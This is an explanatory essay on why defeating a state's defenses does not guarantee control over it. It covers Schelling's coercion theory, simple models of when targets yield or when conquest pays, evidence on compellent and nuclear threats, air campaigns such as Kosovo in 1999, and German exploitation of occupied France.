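# Why defeating an adversary's defenses does not guarantee control over it

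## Breaking defenses, coercing and governing

Destroying another state's defenses does not guarantee control over that state. An attacker can sink its navy, disable its air defenses and scatter its army, but the government may still refuse the attacker's demands, or no government may remain to accept them. The best-known modern treatment of this distinction is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. The distinction has come up again in discussions of artificial intelligence, where some writers expect one state to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

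"Victory" can mean at least three things. The first is defeating the enemy's armed forces, so that they can no longer stop the attacker's planes, ships or troops. The second is compliance, in which the enemy government survives but hands over a province or ends a weapons program because it expects refusing to be worse. The third and most demanding is direct rule over a population, in which the outside power collects taxes and runs the police, alone or through local officials. The American war with Mexico ended in compliance. After US troops captured Mexico City in 1847, the Mexican government conceded the northern territories that Washington wanted, and the United States did not have to keep governing the rest of the country.

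### Brute force and coercion

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling (1966) used the term brute force for taking or destroying something directly, which requires more strength than the adversary has but no decision from the adversary. Coercion requires the adversary to decide to give in. The coercer threatens harm, or keeps inflicting it, until giving in is the adversary's better choice, so the coercer has to know what the adversary treasures and fears. Brute force succeeds when a state uses it, but the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because giving in cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

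Brute force cannot make anyone act. In Schelling's example, force alone cannot even lead a horse to water; the horse has to be dragged, and it still will not drink. A policeman can knock a man out with a blow, but to make him walk to jail he uses a hold that hurts when the man resists and eases when he moves along. Expelling, killing and blocking need no cooperation, but nearly everything else a victor may want does, including a surrender, which somebody has to order and others have to obey.

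Brute force and coercion can look alike from the outside. Schelling wrote that hunting down Comanches and exterminating them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion. The same bombing can also affect citizens and their government differently. The raids on London in 1940 threatened Londoners with pain and might have panicked them. For Churchill's government, the raids meant disrupted transport and lost working hours, and it was not going to change its policy for fear of a few casualties.

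Scholars disagree about whether a state can coerce an adversary it has already defeated. Mendes (2019) reports that under Robert Pape's definition, coercion succeeds only if the adversary still has the means to resist. Whatever a state extracts from an adversary that can no longer resist may be a victory in war, but it counts as a failure of coercion. Schelling saw the defeated adversary as a typical case for coercive bargaining, and wrote that military victory was often only "the price of admission." He took an example from Xenophon, the Greek soldier and writer, who served under a Persian commander in Asia Minor. Troops had dispersed the enemy and occupied the land, but the commander wanted the people to submit. He burned the villages and sent prisoners into the hills to warn the people there that he would burn their villages and crops too unless they came down, settled in their houses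 and submitted.

Ruling a conquered people also relies on coercion. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, and Schelling attributed its submission to violence that the Germans held back. An occupied country may be quiet because the occupier's threats work so well that it seldom has to carry them out. But an occupier has to coerce millions of people who each decide every day whether to obey, while an ultimatum is aimed at one cabinet that may decide only once.

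### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is coercion meant to stop an adversary from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is coercion meant to make it act, stop an action already under way or give something up. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, Schelling argued that the two differ in timing and in who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road deters, because the next driver to come along must decide whether to crash. To make the parked car move, the second driver has to build up so much speed that only the parked driver can still prevent the collision. A deterrer threatens harm *if* the target acts, while a compeller often has to inflict harm *until* the target acts, because the threat is hard to believe before the harm begins. The compeller therefore has to choose a form of harm it can sustain.

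Most writers think compellence is harder than deterrence, and Schelling gave several of the reasons. A compellent demand needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. The demand also needs a stopping point, because "go back", unlike "stop where you are", leaves unclear how far the target must go. The target may also doubt that the first demand will be the last. A deterrer proves its good faith every day that it does not shoot, while a compeller who says "move back a mile" cannot easily show that it will not ask for a second mile. Retreat is also visible. China could leave alone Quemoy, an island held by its Nationalist rivals on Taiwan, and keep saying that it would take it in its own good time, but the Soviet Union could hardly claim in 1962 that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

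Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state demanded a material change from another and backed the demand with a threat of force. Explicit deadlines were rare because leaders like to keep their options open, so whether a deadline helps should be tested rather than built into the definition of compellence. Whether a threat counts as deterrence or compellence can also depend on who is judging it. Washington saw its threats against China over Taiwan in the 1950s as deterrence, but critics of that reading argued that to Beijing they looked like pressure to accept a divided country. Echevarria (2018), in *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, adds that scholars have questioned since the 1980s whether compellence is harder than deterrence. The two are difficult to compare because deterrence succeeds when nothing happens,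 and nobody can be sure that the threat was the reason.

Compellence does sometimes work cleanly. By June 1945, French forces under de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, intending to annex it, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The army depended completely on those supplies, so it withdrew. The demand was small and exact, and Truman could easily stop and restart the shipments.

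A coercer can use punishment or denial. Punishment makes refusal more painful, for instance by bombing or blockading things the target values. Denial convinces the target that its strategy cannot succeed. Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020) finds both at work in the Gulf War of 1991. Air strikes on Iraq served largely to compel its withdrawal from Kuwait, while strikes inside Kuwait served mainly to weaken the Iraqi forces there. If the Iraqi army stayed, an invasion would drive it out by brute force. Pape's scheme for air campaigns adds two more categories, risk (threatening gradually greater harm) and decapitation (attacking leaders and their communications). According to War on the Rocks, critics often found the fourfold division too mechanistic.

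### When a target yields

A threat gives the target a choice only if compliance averts the harm. "One more step and I shoot" must also imply that the speaker will not shoot if the other person stops. Strategists call this believable promise "assurance." If the target expects to suffer either way, it may as well keep what it has.

A short inequality makes the point exact. Let *H* be the harm, *p* the chance of suffering it after refusing and *q* the chance of suffering it after complying. Let *D* be the value to the target of what the coercer demands, and *F* the expected cost of later demands that giving in would invite. A target that refuses expects to lose *pH*. One that complies expects to lose *qH* + *D* + *F*. It yields when complying is the cheaper course, that is, when

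(*p* − *q*)*H* > *D* + *F*.

Suppose *H* = 100, *p* = 0.9 and *D* + *F* = 70, in whatever units the target uses to weigh its losses. If the target sees a 10 percent chance of being hit after complying (*q* = 0.1), the left side is 80 and it yields. If it sees a 30 percent chance, the left side is 60 and it refuses, even though the threat is just as severe and believable. Making punishment for refusal certain would not be enough to change the second result, because raising *p* to 1 only brings the left side to 70, a tie. If *q* equals *p*, the left side is zero however large *H* is, so increasing the threatened harm cannot make the target comply.

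Denial works on *D*, because a target that expects to lose the stake anyway gives up less by conceding it. Suppose the 70 is made up of *D* = 50 and *F* = 20, and battlefield events have convinced the target that it has a 40 percent chance of losing the stake even if it refuses. Conceding now costs it (0.6 × 50) + 20 = 50, so the 60 on the left is enough to make it concede.

In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) groups the usual explanations for failed threats in a way that matches these terms. The target may doubt the threat or find it bearable (*p* and *H*), the demand may be too large (*D*), or concessions may weaken the target in later disputes (*F*). Pauly argues that scholars and officials have focused on threats and neglected *q*, the pain a target expects even if it complies.

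A coercer might punish a target that has complied for several reasons. It may want a war and be using the demand as a pretext. It may have tied several demands to a single penalty, so that meeting one brings no relief. South Africa's leaders in the 1980s, for example, expected sanctions over apartheid whatever they did about nuclear weapons. The coercer may not control its allies or its own legislature. Or the concession may reveal new misdeeds and lead to new threats. Iraqi leaders in the 1990s came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

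Once a state has broken its adversary's defenses, nothing stops its next strike, so *p* goes up. But nothing stops it from striking after the adversary complies, or from making further demands, so *q* and *F* may go up too. Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma, because what a coercer does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise less believable. Suppose that destroying the target's air defenses raises *p* from 0.9 to 1 and *q* from 0.1 to 0.35. The left side then drops from 80 to 65, and the coercer fails where it would have succeeded before destroying the defenses.

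*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) provides some experimental evidence for the pattern. The researchers asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognize its sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. They randomly varied which side had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam over other islands or had made further demands. Greater Chinese power made the threats more credible and the assurances less credible. A record of keeping the bargain made the assurances more credible, and respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threats and the assurances. Because the respondents were members of the public considering an imaginary crisis, the results are better evidence for the direction of these effects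 than for how much they would matter to a cabinet under attack. The paper also leaves open whether power has the larger effect on threats or on assurances.

Cebul and colleagues also disagree with Sechser about why weak states hold out. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that a weak state may defy a stronger one to build a reputation for toughness and so discourage later demands. This is an example of *F*. In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) examined more than 200 coercive threats and found support for the corollary that states give in more readily when they expect no further challenges. Cebul and colleagues think the motive is often simpler. The target believes that the coercer will make more demands whether or not it complies, so it sees nothing to gain by complying and keeps what it has for as long as it can. A coercer might offer a target worried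 about its reputation compensation for the damage to it, but a target that expects more demands regardless needs a reason to believe that the coercer will stop.

### When holding a territory pays

A victor strong enough to remove the government does not need its consent, but must still deal with the population. Biddle writes that a state that takes down a foreign government becomes responsible for security, justice and the "care and feeding" of the inhabitants until some new structure can take over, a task she calls immense and unavoidably expensive. The defeated side may also turn to irregular warfare after the conventional war ends, and a campaign planned to take months can last years or decades.

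The costs of control are the continuing costs of ruling people after their defeat: troops, police, administrators, information, losses to resistance and political support at home. Write *C* for their yearly total, *E* for the yearly gain from the territory and *W* for the one-time cost of the war. Over *T* years conquest pays when

*T*(*E* − *C*) > *W*.

Suppose the territory brings in 20 a year and costs 30 a year to control. After a war that cost 100, the conqueror has lost 150 by the end of five years. If better weapons cut the cost of the war to 10, the loss after five years is only 60, but it still grows by 10 every year, so the conqueror never makes a profit. If the annual cost of control, *C*, also falls to 12, the territory brings in a net 8 a year and repays the war in 1.25 years. With *C* at 12, even the war that cost 100 would be repaid in 12.5 years.

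Military superiority mostly affects *W*, while *C* depends largely on the compliance condition applied to individuals. For someone deciding whether to hide a fighter or report one, *p* is the chance that the occupier will punish people who help the resistance, and *q* is the chance that people who stay out of it will be arrested or bombed. An occupier that cannot tell the two groups apart lowers *p* and raises *q*. Telling them apart takes informers, patrols and clerks, so the size of the garrison matters, as would any saving that AI could bring to surveillance or administration.

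### Honor, factions and mistakes

Both conditions treat their terms as separate quantities that a single calculating actor can add up, but pressure can change the value of the thing in dispute. Secretary of State Dulles used to say that the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy but could not leave it under duress, and greater Chinese pressure always strengthened the American resolve to stay. Schelling saw the same danger in the bombing of North Vietnam, which might strengthen Hanoi's wish to comply while making compliance more humiliating. In the terms used here, a rise in *H* also raises *D*. Private or vague demands can spare the target some embarrassment, but they leave it less sure what would satisfy the coercer.

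Echevarria thinks the problem is more basic, because a theory of rational concession leaves out passion and the possibility that one side will accept any loss. He quotes Schelling's later remark that the Viet Cong "weren't rational." The inequality can still fit their behavior if they put an enormous value on *D*, but inferring that value from the outcome explains nothing. The inequality is therefore useful only where there is independent evidence of what the target wanted and feared.

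The effect of the harm *H* also depends on who suffers it. Leaders attached to a cause will often let their population bear the pain, as Biddle notes in summarizing Pape's work on bombing. Schelling himself warned against treating a government as a person. Japan's surrender in 1945 owed as much to shifts of power inside its government as to changes of mind. Some of Hitler's generals could be coerced even though he could not, but their attempt to remove him failed. The yearly balance of an occupation has the same problem, because the people who collect *E* may not be the ones who bear *C*. A government may also hold a territory at a loss for reasons of security or prestige. *E* and *C* can also rise together, since heavier taxes or requisitions may provoke resistance.

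The probabilities are beliefs, which can be wrong or impossible for the coercer to change. After American forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao concluded that war with the United States was coming anyway, and later American promises of restraint did not sway him.

Womack's *Contra Schelling* (2025) traces such failures to Schelling's premises, above all the assumption that the stronger side's demands will prevail. Womack, a specialist on China and Vietnam, observes that Schelling could not imagine in 1966 that a "third-rate adversary" like North Vietnam would go on resisting after its cities were bombed. This describes Schelling's confidence fairly, but his 1966 book also contains much of the case against it. Schelling allowed that Washington might not know how much control Hanoi had over the Viet Cong, and that Hanoi might not know either. Womack's other objection is harder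 to answer. In a world of many connected states, coercion also damages relations with third parties, and neither inequality includes that harm.

Coercion also requires that the target be able to do what the coercer asks, as Schelling's doubt about Hanoi suggests. A government can decide to disarm a militia, but the militia may not obey. Strikes that kill the government's ministers and cut its communications may bring it closer to giving in, but may also leave nobody whose order to stop fighting would reach the troops.

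## How often threats and bombing make states comply

States comply with military threats fairly often, but the measured rate depends on what researchers count as a threat and as success. Sechser collected 210 compellent threats made from 1918 to 2001. Each came with an explicit demand, though the challenger could convey the threat of force through either words or troop movements. He excluded threats between states already at war and threats against rebels or terrorist groups. He also excluded cases in which the challenger had already seized what it wanted, because the target could then comply by doing nothing. He included bluffs and demands that the challenger hoped the target would reject, because the insincerity is often obvious only in hindsight.

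Sechser scored each case on compliance and compulsion. Compliance is whether the target voluntarily met the demands in full, in part or not at all. Compulsion is how much the challenger eventually got by using force. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990 and a coalition then drove its army out, so the threat failed even though the war succeeded. Sechser did not credit the challenger on either score if the target acted later for unrelated reasons. Iran released its American hostages in 1981, but the American threat of force had faded by then, so he did not count the release as a success.

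In Sechser's data, targets complied in full with 87 of 210 compellent threats, or 41 percent. Two studies of deterrence that he cites found success rates of about 59 and 50 percent. These figures fit the common view that compellence is harder than deterrence, but Sechser called the comparison tentative because the two kinds of threat arise in different circumstances.

| Feature of the challenger | Success with it | Success without it |
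|---|---|---|
| Spends more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 (36%) | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| Has nuclear weapons when the target has none | 6 of 33 (18%) | 81 of 177 (46%) |
| Mobilizes troops or makes another show of force | 81 of 162 (50%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Is a democracy | 26 of 65 (40%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |

These comparisons don't control for other factors. The show-of-force row fits the idea that targets take threats more seriously once the challenger has committed resources to them. The top two rows are harder to explain, because the states best able to carry out their threats were the least successful at getting their way by threatening.

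### Why stronger challengers fail more often

Sechser's explanation, Goliath's Curse, is that a weak state may defy a strong one to discourage later demands. A challenger that understood this could ask for less or offer something in return. But Sechser argues that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate how much the target cares about its reputation, and so offer too little.

Strength also tempts a challenger to ask for more. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, shows this with a simple model. The target holds something worth 1, and the coercer demands a share of it. If the target refuses, they fight a war for the whole, which the coercer wins with probability *m*. War costs the coercer *a*. It costs a tough target *t* and a weak target a larger amount, *b*, and the coercer does not know which kind it faces. A tough target will give up at most *m* + *t*, because that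 is what it expects to lose by fighting. A weak one will give up as much as *m* + *b*. The coercer can ask for the smaller amount and be sure of getting it, or ask for the larger amount and risk a war. The gamble pays when the probability that the target is tough is below

(*b* − *t*) / (*a* + *b*).

A coercer with *m* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.2, facing a target for which *b* = 0.15 and *t* = 0.05, should gamble only if the chance of a tough target is below about 29 percent. With a better army, it wins more often, suffers less and does more damage. If *m* = 0.6, *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.1, the threshold rises to 50 percent. When 40 percent of targets are tough, the weaker coercer asks for 0.45 and always gets it, while the stronger one asks for 0.9 and 40 percent of its targets refuse. The stronger coercer still averages 0.74 after subtracting its losses from war, compared with 0.45 for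 the weaker one. Its threats fail more often because it does well enough in war to risk refusal for a larger gain.

The curse appears when the two sides may meet again. Let δ be the present value of a second dispute. A weak target that gives in reveals its weakness and will face the larger demand next time, so it refuses anything above *m* + *b* − δ(*b* − *t*). The last term, δ(*b* − *t*), is the model's version of *F*. When δ is 0.5, this term is 0.05 for the weaker coercer and 0.1 for the stronger. The stronger coercer therefore has to lower its opening demand from 0.9 to 0.8 for weak targets to accept it. Even targets that would have preferred to settle will refuse a coercer that overlooks this.

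Sechser's main example is Finland. In the autumn of 1939 Stalin demanded territory and bases there to protect Leningrad from a German attack. He did not believe the Finns would dare resist. His negotiators spent months trying to find out how much Finland would concede, but he budged little from his original terms. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

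The model leaves out counteroffers, allies and the conduct of the war, which it treats as a single lottery. It also implies that the failure rate of threats is a poor guide to the value of military power. A state with overwhelming force might see most of its threats rejected and still gain from making them, provided that it loses little in the wars that follow and that those wars deliver what it demanded. War can deliver territory, but it often does not make a government change its policy or police its own population differently.

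### Nuclear threats

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, found no evidence that nuclear weapons make threats more successful, although they should have the clearest effect if greater power to hurt makes targets comply. They used the same dataset but counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Sechser's original article counted Czechoslovakia's compliance with Soviet demands in 1968 as a success, but *Standoffs* counts it as a failure because Soviet troops went in first. Counting each challenger and target as a separate pair, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and others 32 percent. After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for the conventional balance, the stakes and other factors, the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The result did not change when they measured the size of arsenals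 instead of possession, or when they counted partial compliance or threats that involved limited force.

They attribute this null result to the limits of nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike cannot free hostages or take a city intact, and a state that used one to win a minor dispute would face worldwide retaliation, such as sanctions and hostile alliances. A coercer rarely has enough at stake to make a nuclear threat believable. North Korea kept the crew of the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968 despite American threats, and the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001.

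Downes and Glaser object that most of these crises had no nuclear element (*Compelling with the Bomb?*, a 2024 working paper published in 2026 as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*). They found a nuclear signal in only six of the fifty threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser's data. They searched instead for demands that a state backed with an open or implied threat to use a nuclear weapon, and found ten since 1945. They judge that three worked: the American threats to Japan in August 1945 and over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. The disagreement arises partly because Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons makes a state's ordinary threats more effective, while Downes and Glaser asked whether threatening to use them works.

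Downes and Glaser also explain when a nuclear advantage should help a state coerce another. In most crises, both sides know from the start what weapons the other has. States that care little about the dispute, or have little to fight with, drop out early. Those still in the contest when a nuclear threat comes are about equally matched, so nobody can predict the winner from the size of the arsenals, and the outcome depends on what each side does next to show its determination. But if the threat takes the target by surprise, the target has had no chance to drop out, so a large nuclear advantage should help the coercer. For example, Japan did not know the atomic bomb existed, and Khrushchev had expected to install his missiles in Cuba before Washington noticed.

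Soviet threats against China in 1969 worked more slowly. After border clashes that March, Moscow wanted Beijing to reopen talks about the frontier. In June, Soviet bombers practiced attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, but Beijing kept refusing. In August, Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike on the real sites. After the head of the CIA leaked these inquiries, China's leaders came to fear an imminent attack and agreed to talk, but they conceded nothing in the talks.

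All three successes are open to dispute. The Soviet Union invaded Manchuria three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and historians still argue about which event influenced the emperor more. In the Cuban crisis, Kennedy made concessions, including a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev had decided to withdraw his missiles before he learned that American nuclear forces had gone to their second-highest alert, though he already feared that an invasion of Cuba would end in nuclear war. Two of the seven failures were so vague or so badly executed that Downes and Glaser think they barely qualify as nuclear threats. Without them, the success rate would be three in eight. Surprise worked in two cases out of four and the slower path in one out of six. Their theory may be right, but ten cases are too few to test it.

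### Bombing as coercion

Whereas Sechser counted threats, Pape (1996) studied bombing that had already begun. *Bombing to Win* examines more than thirty air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. Pape coded 40 cases and studied Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq at length. In each case he asked whether military pressure had made the target accept the attacker's political demands, and how much of that pressure had come from the air. He concluded that bombing can coerce by denial, which means wrecking the enemy's strategy for winning or holding what is in dispute, but not by striking civilians, the economy or the leadership. In his view, coercion from the air is harder than enthusiasts of air power hope.

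Denial may work better because it does not depend on how much harm the target will tolerate. An army that has lost its supply lines cannot hold a province, however much its government is willing to endure. But denial weakens the target's reason to refuse only when the attacker could take what it demands anyway, as with occupied territory. It gives the attacker much less leverage when the target's own officials would have to carry out the demand.

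Pape's results also depend on his rule that surrender after decisive defeat does not count as successful coercion. An Air University essay on *Bombing to Win* applies this rule to the Second World War and finds that denial failed against both Germany and Japan. Downes and Glaser, however, count Japan's surrender as a success for nuclear compellence. By August 1945 Japan had lost the war at sea and in the air, but its leaders still hoped that the losses involved in a fight to the finish would bring them better terms. Whether Japan was defeated or coerced depends on how those terms are defined, so more evidence about the bombing will not settle the question.

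In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter statistically analyzed attempts at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. They found that success was more likely when the target's military was more vulnerable, but that civilian vulnerability made no detectable difference. This supports Pape, but it is not independent confirmation because the two studies draw largely on the same wars. Neither study addresses how bombing affects villagers' loyalty, which mattered more in South Vietnam's hamlets than any single government decision.

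### Kosovo in 1999

Kosovo is a hard case because Serbia gave in to an air campaign without an invasion, and several pressures on it peaked at about the same time. Kosovo was then a Serbian province with an ethnic Albanian majority. In 1998 Serbian forces fought Albanian separatists there and drove many civilians from their homes. NATO threatened air strikes, and that October the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, pulled back some units and let in unarmed observers, but the fighting resumed. Sechser and Fuhrmann list the threat meant to stop ethnic cleansing among those that failed.

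At talks in Rambouillet in early 1999, Western governments demanded that Serbia withdraw most of its forces from Kosovo, grant the province self-government and admit a NATO-led force. The draft agreement also gave NATO personnel free passage through all of Yugoslavia. It promised a meeting after three years to decide how to settle Kosovo's final status, taking account of the will of its people. Belgrade could read this as a path to independence. Milošević refused, and NATO began bombing on March 24. Serbian forces responded by expelling hundreds of thousands of Albanians.

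Milošević accepted terms on June 3, and NATO suspended the bombing a week later, after 78 days. He agreed to withdraw all his soldiers and police from Kosovo, which was more than Rambouillet had required, and to admit an international force with NATO at its core. The terms were milder than Rambouillet's in other respects. They limited the force to Kosovo and put it under a United Nations mandate, and they dropped the deadline for a meeting on final status. The Security Council also reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty. The threat of bombing had failed, but the bombing itself ended in a concession by a government that still had an army.

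One explanation is that the bombing itself made Milošević yield. NATO first bombed air defenses and troops, then bridges, factories and the power grid, so by May the war was hurting Serbia's cities and the people close to Milošević. If this explanation is right, punishment worked, which Pape's findings give reason to doubt. Denial from the air is a less likely explanation, because much of the Serbian army in Kosovo survived by hiding and using decoys.

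Another explanation is that Milošević feared a ground war. President Clinton said at first that he did not intend to send troops into Kosovo to fight, but by mid-May he said he would not rule out any option, and Britain was pressing for an invasion. If Milošević expected to lose the province anyway, he had less reason to hold out. But when he gave in, NATO had neither agreed on an invasion nor assembled the troops for one.

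The third candidate is Russia, which had opposed the bombing. As long as it did, Milošević could hope that NATO would split or that Russia would get him better terms. That hope ended in early June, when the Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, and Finland's president, Martti Ahtisaari, delivered the terms together in Belgrade. Russia's part in the settlement may also have made NATO's promise to stop more believable, which would lower *q*, the expected harm after complying.

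These explanations are compatible because the pressures reinforced each other. Losing Russia's support would have mattered little to Milošević without the bombing, and the prospect of an invasion was worse for a country that had already lost much of its power supply and its only powerful friend. Because all three pressures grew within a few weeks, we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed. But it is evidence that bombing can be part of a successful campaign to compel a state, at least when the demand is for a withdrawal that a functioning government can order. After the withdrawal, NATO and the United Nations had to police and administer Kosovo themselves.

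### Concessions and refusals that leave no record

These success rates cover only cases in which a state made a threat. They leave out governments that gave way beforehand because they expected one, and a strong state probably gets more of those concessions than a weak one. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong state and a weak state each want something from 100 other governments. Sixty give the strong state what it wants before it threatens anyone. It threatens the remaining 40, and 14 comply. Five give the weak state what it wants without being threatened. It then threatens the 20 it thinks will comply, and 12 do. The recorded success rates are 35 percent for the strong state and 60 percent for the weak one, close to the figures in Sechser's data, even though the strong state got what it wanted from 74 governments and the weak one from 17.

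Social scientists call this a selection effect because the process that decides which cases enter the data also shapes the pattern in them. It can also raise the recorded rate of compliance, if leaders who expect a refusal never make the threat. A state may threaten a richer opponent only when it has some local advantage or knows that the opponent cares little about the issue.

Sechser and Fuhrmann checked their nuclear data for selection in three ways. First, if nuclear powers failed because they picked harder fights, their demands should concern territory or leadership more often than other states' demands. But 51 percent of nuclear powers' demands did, compared with 72 percent of other states'. Second, nuclear weapons gave no consistent advantage when the researchers analyzed high-stakes and low-stakes crises separately. Third, the result held when they estimated the chance that a state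 makes a threat together with the chance that the threat succeeds. Such a model can adjust only for the causes of threats that researchers have measured, and nobody has counted the concessions that states make silently, before any threat. Downes and Glaser doubt that states have made many such concessions in anticipation of nuclear threats, because a concession large enough to matter would be visible and a government usually does better to wait and see whether the threat comes.

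Robert Art and Patrick Cronin examined 15 prominent American attempts at coercive diplomacy and found no complete success, according to Cebul and colleagues. This sample probably undercounts successes, because a crisis that ends with a quick concession is less likely to become prominent.

How researchers classify wars can also bias the count in either direction. Some widely used datasets record the Gulf War as a crisis victory for the United States, so studies that rely on them credit American threats with a result that American armies achieved. An older dataset has the opposite flaw. It counts every war as a failed compellent threat, including the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, although neither attacker had made a demand beforehand. Sechser's separate scores avoid both errors, but his data stop in 2001, before the American ultimatum to Saddam Hussein in 2003 and the Iran campaign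 of 2026.

### Small samples

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that American threats have become less effective because war now places less of a burden on American voters. Volunteer soldiers, contractors, drones and borrowed money all reduce that burden, so a threat to start a war no longer proves that Washington cares much about the outcome. Her evidence includes a fall in the success rate of American threats from 55 percent during the Cold War to 25 percent afterward.

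Reviewing the book in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser points out that these percentages come from 19 cases, 11 in the first period and 8 in the second. That means there were six successes in the first period and two in the second. If the true success rates were the same in both periods, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in five.

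Sechser also doubts three of the six Cold War successes. Chamberlain credits a secret nuclear threat in 1953 with ending the Korean War, but there is no evidence that the message reached China. She credits a naval deployment in 1970 with stopping Syria's invasion of Jordan. Sechser thinks the ships were there to deter the Soviet Union, and that breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks. The third case is the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972, after which North Vietnam signed a peace agreement almost identical to one it had accepted three months earlier. If all three are counted as failures, the Cold War rate drops to 27 percent and the decline disappears. Sechser does not insist on that coding, since the cases are ambiguous, but the finding of a decline is weak because it depends on how they are coded.

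Some of the other figures also depend on a few cases. Recoding one case would change Downes and Glaser's 30 percent by ten percentage points. Sechser's figure for challengers with a nuclear advantage is based on six successes in 33 cases. Three more successes would raise it from 18 to 27 percent, still well below the 46 percent for other challengers. His comparison by military spending uses all 210 threats and would hold even if many were recoded, although selection could still explain it.

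Sechser draws a different lesson from Chamberlain's case studies. If using force required little sacrifice from the United States, its enemies would have no reason to doubt that it would keep going. Bombing had come to require little sacrifice, but the long ground operations needed to impose American terms on a stubborn opponent still required a great deal. Before and during the 2011 air campaign against Libya, Muammar Gaddafi could be fairly sure that no American army would occupy his country, and President Obama said publicly that the United States would not send ground troops.

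## German and Soviet rule over conquered Europe in the 1940s

In the 1940s, Germany exploited most of western Europe, and the Soviet Union crushed armed resistance in its new western borderlands. These cases are the strongest evidence against the view, held by many scholars of international relations, that conquering a modern country no longer pays because nationalism makes its people too costly to rule. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) argued that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling the defeated to collaborate.

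Liberman thinks economic development makes a country richer and also easier for a conqueror to exploit. Much of an industrial country's wealth is in factories, banks and railways, which a small staff can supervise, while a peasant economy's wealth is scattered across thousands of farms. Tax rolls and company accounts show an occupier what there is to take. People who depend on wages and rations also have a lot to lose, so the occupier can threaten them without shooting anyone. Liberman estimates that a conquered country is worth half as much economically as a committed ally, and considers that estimate conservative.

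He leaves out the costs of the war and of retaliation by other states, and concedes that conquest usually doesn't pay once they are included. In the terms used earlier, he asks whether the yearly gain, *E*, exceeds the cost of control, *C*, but not whether the difference ever repays the cost of the war. He judges that conquest failed to pay in Belgium during the First World War and in the first phase of the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, and blames both failures on a lack of ruthlessness. That explanation is informative only if an occupier's ruthlessness can be judged without knowing whether the occupation paid.

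### What Germany took from France

Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. Marshal Pétain's government moved to Vichy, in the unoccupied south, and kept control of economic policy across most of the country. The Germans charged it 400 million francs a day for the occupation. This was far more than their garrison cost, so France also paid for part of Germany's war elsewhere. The Germans also fixed an exchange rate that overvalued their currency by at least half, which made French goods cheap for them.

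*How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes how the Banque de France credited francs to a German account, which German agencies used to buy French goods. The head of the German economic delegation told the French that with such sums the Germans could "buy the whole of France." To keep prices from rising sharply, Vichy rationed goods, controlled wages and prices, and steered savings into government bonds. Taxes covered 30 percent of the payments to Germany, borrowing 36 percent and new money 34 percent.

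| Year | French payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The shares are somewhat too high because official GDP missed a large black market, but the payments exclude looting and uncompensated requisitions. Germany occupied France for only part of the year in both 1940 and 1944. After adjusting for inflation, Occhino and colleagues put total payments at 111 percent of France's 1939 GDP. Many Germans considered their own reparations after the First World War ruinous, but those paid between 1923 and 1931 came to 83 percent of a year's GDP, and Germany borrowed more abroad in those years than it repaid.

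France was the largest contributor. According to Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War*, funds from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output, and Germany mobilized richer countries more thoroughly than poorer ones, as Liberman's argument predicts. Denmark was also developed but delivered only about a tenth, so politics mattered as well as wealth. German control was incomplete even in the Netherlands, where clandestine production amounted to 20 to 25 percent of farm output.

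### Why French officials cooperated

Germany needed few of its own people to run occupied France. In 1942 it had only a few thousand administrators and police there, apart from its troops, while the French police had about 100,000 men. French prefects, tax collectors and central bankers did most of the daily work. In July 1942, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris for deportation. The French also ran transit camps for deportees (Merriman, 2008).

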